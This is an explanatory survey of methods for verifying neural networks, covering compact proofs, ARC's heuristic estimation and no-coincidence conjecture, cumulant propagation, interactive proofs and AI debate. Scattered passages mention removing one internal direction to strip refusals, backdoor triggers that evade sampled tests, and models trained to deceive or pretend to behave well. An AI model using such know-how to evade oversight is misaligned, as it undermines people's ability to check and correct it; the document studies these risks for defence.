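Researchers usually test many sets on one batch of prompts and report the best score, which favours sets that scored well on that batch by chance. Claims that were false by half a percentage point were confirmed 38% of the time with 100 prompts and still 16% of the time with 2,000.

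The experiments also show that equally accurate models can differ internally. Three models from one family recall capital cities with at least 99.9% accuracy. At the 90% threshold, the model with 1.5 billion weights needs exactly two heads to carry the answer, while the versions with 0.5 and 3 billion weights need three. Carrying the answer is a weaker condition than being able to produce it alone, because the rest of the model keeps running during the intervention and the heads may pass on an answer that many other components helped to compute.

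### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove facts about it without trying every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on 151 transformers trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer, one attention head and no ReLU network. Their average accuracy is 99.92%.

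The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates the average. The order of the numbers has little effect.

Each proof consists of a program that calculates a lower bound on accuracy from the weights, and an argument that the program's result never exceeds the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

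| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic with a simplified attention pattern | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 31.6% |

Brute force runs the model on all 16.8 million sequences. The cubic proof checks only combinations of three values. This is enough because attention computes a weighted average, so for a given largest number and last number, the worst case occurs when all the remaining smaller numbers are the same. The sub-cubic proofs can skip these combinations because attention increases steadily with the size of the number.

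The advantage over brute force grows with the length of the list. For a network that finds the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, or 2^70 times as many as training GPT-3. The cubic proof takes under two minutes and guarantees 88.4% accuracy.

Random testing would estimate the accuracy more precisely with little computation, so these proofs are mainly useful as a test of understanding. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs generally leave fewer features of the model unexplained. Among proofs of similar length, bounds were tighter for models that matched the simplified description more closely.

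A poor proof technique can also produce a weak bound. A quick way to bound f(x, y) + g(y, z) from below is to minimize each term separately and add the results. If f = 10y and g = −10y, with y equal to 0 or 1, the sum is always 0, but the separate minima give −10 because they use different values of y. Moving the part of g that depends only on y into f avoids this loss. Without this step, the sub-cubic bound falls from 70.2% to 34.9%, although the measure of how much remains unexplained stays about the same.

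### Why small errors add up

A description such as "attention increases with the size of the number" doesn't explain everything in the weights, and the part it leaves out looks like noise. A proof has to account for that part too, and if its structure is unknown, the proof has to allow for the worst case. Suppose there are 10,000 errors of size 0.01. If their signs are random and independent, they typically add up to about 1, but in the worst case, where all the signs agree, they add up to 100. Overestimating the error by a factor of 100 in each of three successive steps gives a total overestimate of a factor of a million.

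Gross and colleagues encountered this problem even in one layer. The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices, and one simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, accounts for nearly all of it. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the remainders combine, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy guarantee became trivial. Multiplying out the matrices shows that the errors stay small, but the shorter proof was meant to avoid that calculation.

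They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. One response is to give up worst-case guarantees and estimate the typical effect of the noise. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the project, links to an explanation of this kind for the same model.

Later work has continued to use small models. Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jason Gross and colleagues studied networks that learn group operations, such as combining permutations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for judging interpretability research, includes compact proofs among the ways to grade an explanation. Nobody has shown that compact proofs can be scaled to a large language model.

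### What this means for current practice

Despite the hardness results, heuristic search can lead to reliable claims. He and colleagues used a heuristic search to propose sets of heads, then confirmed nearly all of their claims with new experiments. Checking a proposed mechanism can take little compute even when finding the smallest one is intractable.

Claims that a subnetwork is minimal or complete are harder to justify. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Claudia Shi and colleagues tested whether six published subnetworks preserve the model's behaviour, contain the components responsible for it and have no unnecessary parts. Subnetworks built into a model by hand met these criteria, but those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. Researchers who report a discovered subnetwork should therefore specify which kind of minimality they claim,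 which inputs the claim covers and what replaced the missing components. They should also test the final subnetwork on new prompts.

He and colleagues also applied their method to a safety mechanism. In five models, they confirmed that removing a single direction from the internal vectors reduced refusals from between 65% and 91% of 572 harmful requests to at most 1.4%. This is strong evidence about how these models refuse such requests, but like any test on sampled inputs, it would almost certainly miss a separate mechanism that responds only to a secret trigger phrase.

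## Estimating behaviour from the weights without a proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers proof too strict a standard for large networks, because proofs must assume the worst about how small errors combine. It proposes calculating an estimate that treats quantities as unrelated unless an argument shows otherwise, and revising it whenever someone points out a connection. ARC calls the result a heuristic explanation or heuristic argument.

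For example, suppose we want to estimate how often (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) is true when the three bits are random. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so treating the brackets as independent gives an estimate of 1/16. If someone then points out that both brackets contain x₂, we revise the estimate to 1/8, which is correct. Mathematicians often reason this way when they have no proof. They expect a tenth of the decimal digits of π to be 3s, because nobody has found a reason why 3 should be more or less common than other digits.

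### Probabilities too small to sample

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ultimately wants to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic. Its *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical detector that examines a model's output and reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. If each condition holds on one input in a million and the three are independent, they all hold with probability (10^−6)^3 = 10^−18.

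Random testing would need about 10^18 runs to find one such input, or about 32,000 years at a million runs per second. Estimating each of the three probabilities to within about 10% takes 100 million runs, so estimating all three takes five minutes at the same speed.

The estimate is this small only because it assumes the three conditions are independent. Suppose that one input in a billion triggers all three through a shared cause. The true probability is then about 10^−9, a billion times the estimate, but the shared cause raises each condition's probability by only 0.1%, too little for these tests to detect. We can trust such an estimate only if someone has searched the network thoroughly for connections between the conditions.

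### The no-coincidence conjecture

That search can succeed only if surprising behaviour has a reason someone could point out. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible Boolean circuits. Each gate in such a circuit gives different outputs for different inputs, so the whole circuit rearranges the possible strings of bits.

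Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which receives C and a string of advice π, such that:

- For every C with property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

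To see why property P would be an outrageous coincidence, suppose that a random reversible circuit behaves like a random rearrangement of all strings of 3n bits, as theorists conjecture for deep enough circuits. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. Each has a chance of 2^−n of giving an output that ends in n zeros, so the chance that none of them does is about

(1 − 2^−n)^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

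For n = 10, about a million inputs each have a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, so we would expect about 1,024 successes. The chance of none is about 10^−445. Some circuits nevertheless have property P. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into ones, and anyone who looks at its gates can see why it has the property. The conjecture is that every circuit with property P has a structure that a short string can describe.

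Deciding whether a circuit has property P is coNP-hard, by reduction from unsatisfiability. Given a formula F with n variables, the reduction builds a circuit that reads three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. The circuit leaves x and y unchanged and flips every bit of z exactly when F(x) is false. Running it twice restores the input, so the circuit is reversible.

An input that ends in n zeros has z = 00...0, and its output ends in n zeros exactly when F(x) is true. A forbidden input therefore exists exactly when F is satisfiable, so the circuit has property P exactly when F is *un*satisfiable. (A footnote in ARC's post mistakenly has "satisfiable" here.) The problem is also in coNP, because a forbidden input is a short certificate that P fails.

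If V had to reject every circuit without property P, the advice would certify yes-answers to a coNP-complete problem, so NP would equal coNP, which most theorists doubt. The conjecture only requires V to reject 99% of random circuits, so it is much weaker and could hold even if NP and coNP differ.

V may therefore accept some circuits that lack the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n without any visible pattern. Only 2^n settings of the scrambled bits end in n zeros, and each has a 2^−n chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros, so the chance that none does is about 1/e, or 37%. Some of these circuits therefore have property P by chance, and they may have no describable structure beyond leaving the first n bits alone. V has to accept them on that advice, so it will also accept similar circuits that lack P.

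ARC's first version of the conjecture concerned circuits that output 1 on every input. It was uninteresting because V could test a few random inputs and ignore the advice. ARC accepts that the current version may also need revision. ARC expects that even if the conjecture is true, nobody could prove it from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out circuits that have property P by chance. The conjecture is only about whether the advice exists, not how much work it takes to find.

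### The matching sampling principle

*Competing with sampling* also sets a standard of accuracy for estimates of a network's average output. Suppose the network has weights θ and reads two inputs, a context c and a random input x. The matching sampling principle is that every architecture has an estimator G, and every choice of θ has an explanation π at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that the following holds for every tolerance ε:

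1. G takes no more time than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. Averaged over random contexts, the squared error of G's estimate is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output. This is the expected squared error from 1/ε² random samples.
3. G is mechanistic.

Without the context, π could state the average output and G could copy it. The context prevents this. A context of 100 bits has about 10^30 possible values, so π cannot list the answers for all of them.

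The term "mechanistic" is undefined. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says loosely that a mechanistic estimator deduces its estimate from the network's structure, whereas sampling infers it from examples. Suppose G checks 100 of the 2^100 possible inputs and the network outputs 1 on all of them, while the explanation gives only a default estimate of 0. G should then estimate the average output as 100/2^100, because nothing it has deduced connects the tested inputs with the others. A sampler would estimate 1. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* extends the rule to every part of a network and anything calculated from the network. An estimator may choose at random which inputs to check, as long as it never assumes that the rest are similar.

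This missing definition matters because random sampling meets the first two conditions without any explanation, so the principle is a substantial claim only to the extent that the third condition excludes sampling. Until the definition is supplied, people could also dispute any counterexample to the principle.

Under a suitable reading of "mechanistic", the claim is bold. It implies, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play, and do so at least as accurately as if they had used the same amount of computation to run games. ARC asks only that estimates match sampling, not beat it, because some behaviour has no structure to exploit. Suppose a network's output depends on 10 of its 100 input bits, through a table of 1,024 random-looking entries, 49% of which are ones. The explanation can include which bits matter, but G still has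 to look up the entries. If it has time to look up only half of them, it does only slightly better than sampling.

An explanation is useful only if someone can find it. A second version of the principle therefore requires that, for every training algorithm, there is an explaining algorithm that finds π in at most a constant factor more time than training takes. The explaining algorithm has access to the same random choices as the training algorithm, so it can follow training and build the explanation along the way.

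### Estimating a random network layer by layer

ARC's main success so far is a method called cumulant propagation for networks with random weights, which need no explanation because training has not yet given them any structure. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one.

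1. Start with the inputs. If they are independent standard normal variables, every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and all other cumulants are 0.
2. Multiply by the first layer's weights. The mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means, and similar formulas give the higher cumulants. This step adds no error.
3. Apply the activation function. The method replaces the function with a series of polynomials fitted to a Gaussian with the current mean and variance, then calculates the new cumulants from them. It keeps only cumulants up to some order K, so this step is approximate.
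4. Repeat the last two steps for each layer, and return the means at the output.

The small network ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)) shows where the error comes from. Each inner ReLU has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341, so their difference has mean 0 and variance 0.682. If this difference were Gaussian, the outer ReLU would have mean 0.329. The true mean is 0.282, because the difference is exactly 0 whenever both inputs are negative, which happens a quarter of the time. Correcting for the fourth-order cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.313. In a wide network, each unit sums hundreds of nearly independent terms, so its input is much closer to Gaussian and the corrections shrink faster.

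In a layer of n units, the covariance between two different units is typically about 1/√n, so terms with high powers of it soon become negligible. A unit's variance does not shrink in this way, even in wide networks, so the method uses extra care when calculating cumulants in which the same unit appears more than once.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) proved in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that cumulant propagation can beat sampling. For a network of width n, sampling reaches a mean squared error of about ε² in time proportional to n²/ε², because each run multiplies by n × n matrices. The best version of cumulant propagation takes time proportional to n/ε². At width 256, this makes it 256 times faster, ignoring constant factors, which can be large.

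The theorem holds under four conditions:

- The weights are independent Gaussian variables with variance 2/n.
- The number of layers stays fixed as the width grows.
- The activation functions are polynomials.
- The target ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n², though no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

Each estimate is of one network's average output over random inputs, but the error is bounded only on average over random networks. The method may therefore fail for some choices of weights.

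### Experiments and rare events

Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks, which the theorem does not cover. They obtained nearly exact answers by running each network on about 17 billion inputs. At width 256 with four hidden layers, the best versions of the method beat sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. With two hidden layers, the advantage was a factor of about 1,000. With eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants.

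These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because ARC has not seriously tried to optimise it for real hardware.

For rare events, the team replaced the last ReLU with a unit that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a probability. The method used about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. With that many samples, the typical relative error for an event of probability p is 1/√(5,695p). When p is below 1 in 5,695, this error exceeds 100%, which is worse than always guessing zero. At probabilities 100 times lower than that, sampling has a relative error of about 1,000%, while the new method's was under 30%. The new method beat all the alternatives tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000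 times lower.

Ordinary training may never sample a dangerous event that happens once in a billion runs, so it provides no training signal against the event. An estimate deduced from the weights could include the event, and gradient descent could then reduce its probability. As a first test, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, which was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

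The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has found comparable methods for several other random problems. One, from *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, estimates how many assignments satisfy a random formula with three variables per clause. It builds up the formula one clause at a time and simplifies its description after each step, keeping the information that matters most for the final count. The method roughly matches or beats sampling, up to logarithmic factors. This doesn't conflict with the #P-hardness of counting, because the estimates are approximate and their accuracy is averaged over random formulas. For the permanent of a random 0/1 matrix, ARC's methods still lag behind sampling.

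The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* acknowledges that the methods break down as networks get deeper, even when the networks are random, and invites others to improve on them. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced that the challenge had moved from 8 to 32 layers at width 256 and that its prizes now totalled more than $150,000.

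In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, the entrant skye_nygaard (2026) reports a score 4.2 times better than the sampling reference on 50 public test networks. The entry evaluates every network on the same fixed set of carefully spaced inputs, so it is closer to sampling than to cumulant propagation. However, ARC strongly expects the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

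### A trained network with 432 weights

Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and a method that keeps only low orders will miss them. ARC hopes that an explanation could list the ones that matter and that an algorithm could update the list after each training step. Nobody yet knows how to do this, even for very small networks.

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of such networks, with 8 to 1,408 weights. One of them has 432 weights and 16 hidden units. It reads ten numbers one at a time, reports the position of the second-largest, and is right 95.3% of the time. Researchers at ARC have worked out what some of its units do. For example, two of them, a and b, keep track of the largest number so far. When the number x arrives, they change to approximately

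a′ = ReLU(a + b) and b′ = ReLU(x − a − b).

If both start at 0 and the inputs are 3, 5 and 2, the pair (a, b) becomes (0, 3), then (3, 2), then (5, 0). The sum a + b is always the largest number so far. Two other units each calculate the largest number with one recent input left out, then subtract the latest input. This helps to identify the second-largest number. A fifth unit calculates how far the latest input falls below the largest so far.

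These approximations cover 5 of the 16 units. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections, and the errors grow as the team analyses more complicated units. The team used the idea to design by hand a network that is right 99% of the time, but they have not explained why the trained network is right 95.3% of the time.

Sampling is hard to beat here because the network takes so little computation to run. Testing it on 10,000 random sequences takes about 29 million multiplications and typically gives its accuracy to within 0.2 percentage points. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match this by analysing the weights, and has published the problem as an open challenge. The largest network in the collection that ARC's researchers believe they more or less understand has 32 weights.

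### Counting surprises

ARC uses a measure called surprise accounting to say when a network has been fully understood. It adds the number of coincidences that the explanation relies on to the surprise that remains once we accept the explanation. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly predicting a fair coin toss.

ARC illustrates this with a Boolean circuit that has eight inputs and outputs "true" on all 256 combinations. The two halves of the circuit feed a final OR gate. With no explanation, each "true" has 1 bit of surprise, for a total of 256 bits. Specifying that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit. Since an OR gate outputs "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs, the surprise of each output then falls to log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits.

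| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates do too, so each half is the exact opposite of the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation amounts to a proof, because one of two opposite statements is always true. Other explanations with low totals need not be proofs. Memorised facts can also count as explained under this measure, because a lookup table is a good enough explanation if no other has a lower total.

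ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no higher than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. For a 10-weight network that picks the smaller of two numbers, the explanation takes about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of weights, 4 for comparisons between coefficients, and 22 for two pairs of coefficients that agree to within one part in 2,048. ARC thinks this figure plausibly matches the selection applied in training, but it has no exact count.

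The explanation of the 10-weight network works by checking each region of inputs on which the network is linear. The number of these regions can grow exponentially with depth and soon exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights. A full understanding of a deep network therefore has to be much more compact than a list of regions.

### Objections to the plan

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left very sceptical that its larger plan would succeed. His main worry concerns facts that a network learns from data. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words often appear together in its training text, and its weights contain no deeper reason for it. An explanation of the model has to include some such facts as assumptions. But if it can also include the assumption that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, it could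 fail to reveal a model that only pretends to behave well.

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and returned to lead it in 2026, replied that the explanation may take facts about the data as given, preferably simple ones, but must explain everything the network computes. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, while the claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* adds that training has optimised the weights to look good to people, and possibly to deceive them, but nothing has optimised the outside world in this way. Sampling is therefore acceptable for learning about the data but not about the model.

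Matolcsi also objected that the search for explanations could waste time. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might then run out of time trying to rediscover Newton's theory before it reached anything relevant to deception. Christiano answered that ARC no longer looks for a separate explanation for each behaviour. It now looks for a single explanation, about as large as the model, that helps with typical questions about the model. The estimator handles any remaining unstructured detail with more computation.

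These replies clarify the goal but also make it more ambitious, as Christiano acknowledges. *A Mike's-Eye View* reports that ARC has spent very little time on real-world data and doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case in which pointing out structure repairs a failed estimate.

Cryptography presents another obstacle. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This technique rewrites programs so that, given two equivalent programs of the same size, no fast algorithm can tell which one a rewritten version came from. If someone obfuscated a network this way, studying the finished weights might reveal nothing useful. ARC proposes watching the network during training and recording each structure as it forms. This could help a developer who controls the training, but not an outsider who receives only the weights.

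### How hard explanations are to find

The plan also requires that finding an explanation takes little more computation than training the network. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives an early argument for this. If an explanation needs no more parameters than the model, an exhaustive search for the explanation should take no longer than an exhaustive search for the model.

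The same post describes a case where the explanation is larger than the rules that produce the behaviour. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that follow simple rules, and some of its regularities arise from gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. Describing a complicated travelling pattern can take more bits than describing the rules. But such patterns matter only if they appear often enough by chance, so a search that examines as many random cells as the simulation does should find them too. ARC considered the general claim plausible but had no proof.

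Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) divides the plan into two bets. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than 50–50 odds that finding the explanations is not much harder than finding the phenomena. In a comment, he says that even explaining the AlgZoo networks would be a huge milestone. Another commenter claims to have calculated the 432-weight network's accuracy exactly from its weights, but the code is private, so the public cannot check the calculation.

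Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations for trained networks automatically and efficiently, to extend the methods to networks trained on real data, and to use the explanations to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

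## What a weaker checker can guarantee

In the methods described so far, the checker works alone. A checker can sometimes establish far more by questioning a more powerful system, even an untrusted one.

### Interactive proofs

A certificate for an NP problem is a proof written down in advance. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares it to a book, which a reader can check but cannot question. In an interactive proof, a checker with polynomial running time exchanges messages with a prover that has unlimited computing power, and chooses its questions at random. The protocol must meet two conditions:

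- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover convinces the checker with high probability.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, every prover fails to convince the checker, except with small probability.

The sumcheck protocol shows how random questions help. Suppose the prover claims that exactly four assignments satisfy the formula (x OR y) AND ((NOT x) OR z). The polynomial

g(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy)(1 − x + xz)

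equals 1 on assignments that satisfy the formula and 0 on the others, so the claim is that g adds up to 4 over all eight assignments.

1. The prover adds up g over y and z, leaves x open, and sends the result, s₁(x) = 2 + x − x². The checker confirms that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = 4. It then picks a random number, say 5, and calculates s₁(5) = −18.
2. The prover sets x = 5, adds up over z and sends s₂(y) = 12y − 15. The checker confirms that s₂(0) + s₂(1) = −18, picks 3 and calculates s₂(3) = 21.
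3. The prover sets y = 3 as well and sends s₃(z) = 28 − 35z. The checker confirms that s₃(0) + s₃(1) = 21, picks 2 and calculates s₃(2) = −42.
4. The checker calculates g(5, 3, 2) itself. The result is also −42, so it accepts.

A prover that claims five assignments must send a false first polynomial, such as 2 + 2x − x². Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, so the false polynomial and the true one probably differ at the checker's random number. If they do, the prover must defend a new false value by sending another false polynomial in the next round. This continues until the last step, where the checker checks the value without help. If the checker picks its numbers from 0 to 100, it accepts a false claim with probability at most 4/101.

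For a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses of three variables each, the protocol takes 100 rounds. Checking every assignment would take about 10^30 steps. If both sides calculate modulo a prime larger than 2^100, the checker accepts a false count with probability below 10^−27.

A polynomial-time checker can therefore confirm the answer to a #P-hard problem. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, credits Adi Shamir with the full result in 1992, IP = PSPACE, which means that interactive proofs can settle exactly the problems that an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory. The soundness of these proofs does not depend on any unproven conjecture.

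The prover in these protocols may need exponential time. Lecture slides by Jin (2024) present a 2008 protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum for problems that Boolean circuits can solve. Its prover runs in polynomial time and its checker in nearly linear time. The protocol works through the circuit layer by layer, so the circuit's depth matters.

### Checking a learned rule

In *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, Shafer (2026) asks how a buyer could decide whether to pay $1,000,000 for a model that the company selling it reports is 80% accurate. The buyer can check the accuracy on held-out examples, but that does not show whether a much better model was possible. An interactive proof that the company ran its training program correctly would not show this either, because the company may have trained on poor data.

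Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues formalized the question as PAC verification in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2020). The checker and the prover both have access to data from an unknown distribution. If the prover is honest, the checker must, with high probability, output a rule whose error is at most ε above that of the best rule in a given class. If the prover is dishonest, the checker must, again with high probability, either output such a rule or reject. The protocol is useful if the checker needs less data, or data that is easier to obtain, than it would need to learn the rule itself.

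If some rule in the class makes no errors, checking is easy. To check that the error of the seller's rule is at most 10%, the buyer can test it on about 11,500 examples and accept it if it gets at most 9% wrong. This test accepts a rule with a true error of 8% at least nine times in ten, and rejects one with a true error above 10% at least as often. The test needs the same number of examples for every class, whereas the number needed to learn a rule grows in proportion to the class's VC dimension d.

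When no rule in the class is perfect, the checker must also find out how low the best rule's error is, because an error of 15% could be excellent or poor by comparison. For one class, rules that set a separate cutoff on each of d scales, the prover can help by sending a simplified description of the whole data distribution. If the description is accurate, the checker can use it to work out the lowest error that any rule in the class can achieve.

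Testing such a description takes far fewer examples than producing it. Suppose the prover claims that a million outcomes are equally likely. In 10,000 random draws, about 50 pairs of draws should match. If only half of the outcomes ever occurred, about 100 pairs would match. The checker would see this difference after seeing at most 1% of the outcomes. The number of draws needed grows with the square root of the number of outcomes.

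The description here has about d/ε outcomes, so the checker needs on the order of √d/ε^2.5 examples, compared with d/ε² for learning. With d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1, that is about 316,000 instead of 100 million, ignoring constant factors. Shafer also reports that he and Saachi Mutreja proved in 2023 that the checker needs at least on the order of √d/ε² random examples for every class, so a prover can at best reduce the factor of d to roughly √d.

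The checker can also use data that is easier to get. Goldwasser and colleagues study functions that are combinations of a few parities. Finding the relevant parities is much easier for a learner that can ask for the label of any input it chooses, but in practice such requests may be difficult or impossible. In their protocol, only the prover makes these requests, and the checker uses random examples. The checker can easily measure how well the labels correlate with each parity that the prover names. It needs the further rounds to catch a prover that omits an important parity.

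However, Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a class for which checking takes as many examples as learning, up to a logarithmic factor. Later work has added protocols for other classes, including functions in AC0. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) shows that PAC verification is nearly equivalent to a form of the distribution testing described above. The functions in all these classes are much simpler than those that large neural networks compute.

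### Models that prove each answer

PAC verification certifies a rule's average error, so a user still cannot tell which individual answers are wrong. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to give an answer and then prove it to a fixed checking algorithm. The model's success is guaranteed only on average, with high probability on a random input, but soundness holds in the worst case. On *every* input, the checker accepts a wrong answer with only small probability, whatever model it interacts with.

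They trained a transformer to compute the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and prove that its answer is correct. These proofs are short. For example, to prove that 53 is the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, the model can show that 53 divides both and that 212 − 159 = 53. Any number that divides both also divides their difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. To prove the wrong answer 1, the model would have to write 1 as a multiple of 212 plus a multiple of 159, which is impossible because every such sum is a multiple of 53.

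If a model of this kind proved 95% of its answers, the user could accept those and discard the rest without trusting the model or understanding its weights. But the method needs a checking algorithm already designed for the task. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) therefore studies checkers that are trained networks. A trained checker can handle tasks that have no known formal proof system, but its soundness depends on how well training worked.

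### Debate with unlimited computing power

For many questions, human judgement is the only available check. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two AI systems to debate each other in front of a human judge, who rewards the winner. They modelled the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm and showed that, if both debaters play perfectly, such a judge can correctly decide every problem in PSPACE.

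A simple example is the search for the smallest sufficient reason for a network's decision. One debater names ten features and claims that they fix the decision. The other tries to fill in the remaining features so that the decision changes, and the judge runs the network once to check whether it does. If a sufficient set of ten exists, the first debater can win by naming it, and if none exists, the second can refute any proposal. This debate settles a problem at the Σ2p level with a single run of the network, and debates with enough turns cover all of PSPACE.

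However, the second debater may have to search 10^27 completions to find the one that changes the decision. The theorem allows this because it assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. With realistic limits on computing power, a dishonest debater can exploit the difficulty of this search.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the obfuscated arguments problem with a number that is the product of two large primes. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into intervals, and claims that no interval contains one. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows the number is not prime, so both know that one of the claims about the intervals is false. To win, the honest debater has to say which one, which requires factoring the number. The problem has also arisen in debates between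 people.

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed in 2024, avoids the problem by making the first debater write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest opponent can then find a false step with a reasonable amount of computation, and the judge needs to examine only that step. The disadvantage is that the argument can be long. For a large piece of software, the debater would have to document how and why every part works, including the parts nobody disputes.

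### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' newer protocol still divides a claim into smaller ones, but the second debater, called the estimator, no longer has to find the false one. The first debater is called the prover.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives its probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover predicts whether this probability is too high or too low and divides the question into q subclaims. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, which together imply a new probability for the original question.
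3. If the probability has moved in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains an amount proportional to the change. If it has moved the other way, the prover loses.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats for that subclaim with higher stakes. After d rounds, human judgement settles the last, simple claim.

If an estimator starts with a false probability, either it must correct the probability later or the judge will contradict it. An honest prover gains in both cases, and because the stakes rise, this gain outweighs any earlier losses.

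Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, of which exactly one is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover can't deliberately pick the false subclaim, so the one it picks is probably true and the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover repeats the trick, the error in the next round is at most 0.01, so it gains very little.

### What the debate theorem assumes

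The estimator can also cast doubt on a correct argument by giving each subclaim a small probability of being wrong, so the theorem requires arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. For example, suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that a majority do. If two of the eight are chosen at random and overturned, each has a 1/4 chance of being overturned, but the majority is always lost, so ρ is 4. If the conclusion needed all 12 studies to be positive, ρ would be 12.

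The theorem has two parts:

- If an honest prover can answer every subclaim and its argument is ρ-stable, its average payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however powerful the estimator is.
- For every prover, some estimator limits its average payoff to p/ρ^(d+1) + η, where p is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly and η is a chosen tolerance.

A prover that is often wrong therefore earns less than an honest one could. If the prover's strategy is optimal against an estimator that always responds well, and honest, stable arguments exist for nearly all questions, then the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. The second part does not require stability, so an unstable argument can make the protocol reject a true answer but does not help a dishonest prover.

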